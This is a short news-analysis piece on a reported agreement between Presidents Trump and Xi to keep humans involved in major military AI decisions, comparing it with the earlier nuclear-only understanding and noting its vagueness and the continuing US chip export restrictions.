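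Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This rule on use covers more than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that a nuclear launch is easy to recognise, whereas neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule could require a commander to approve every strike, or only the campaign as a whole.

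The two governments may not describe the agreement in the same way. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they did not include it in any written statement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

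The United States and China have made statements about military use of AI over the past two years but have not yet agreed to limit its development. Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and Bessent said the understanding with Xi would not affect the two countries' competition. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. These restrictions may slow Chinese development, but the United States has not accepted a matching limit on its own development.
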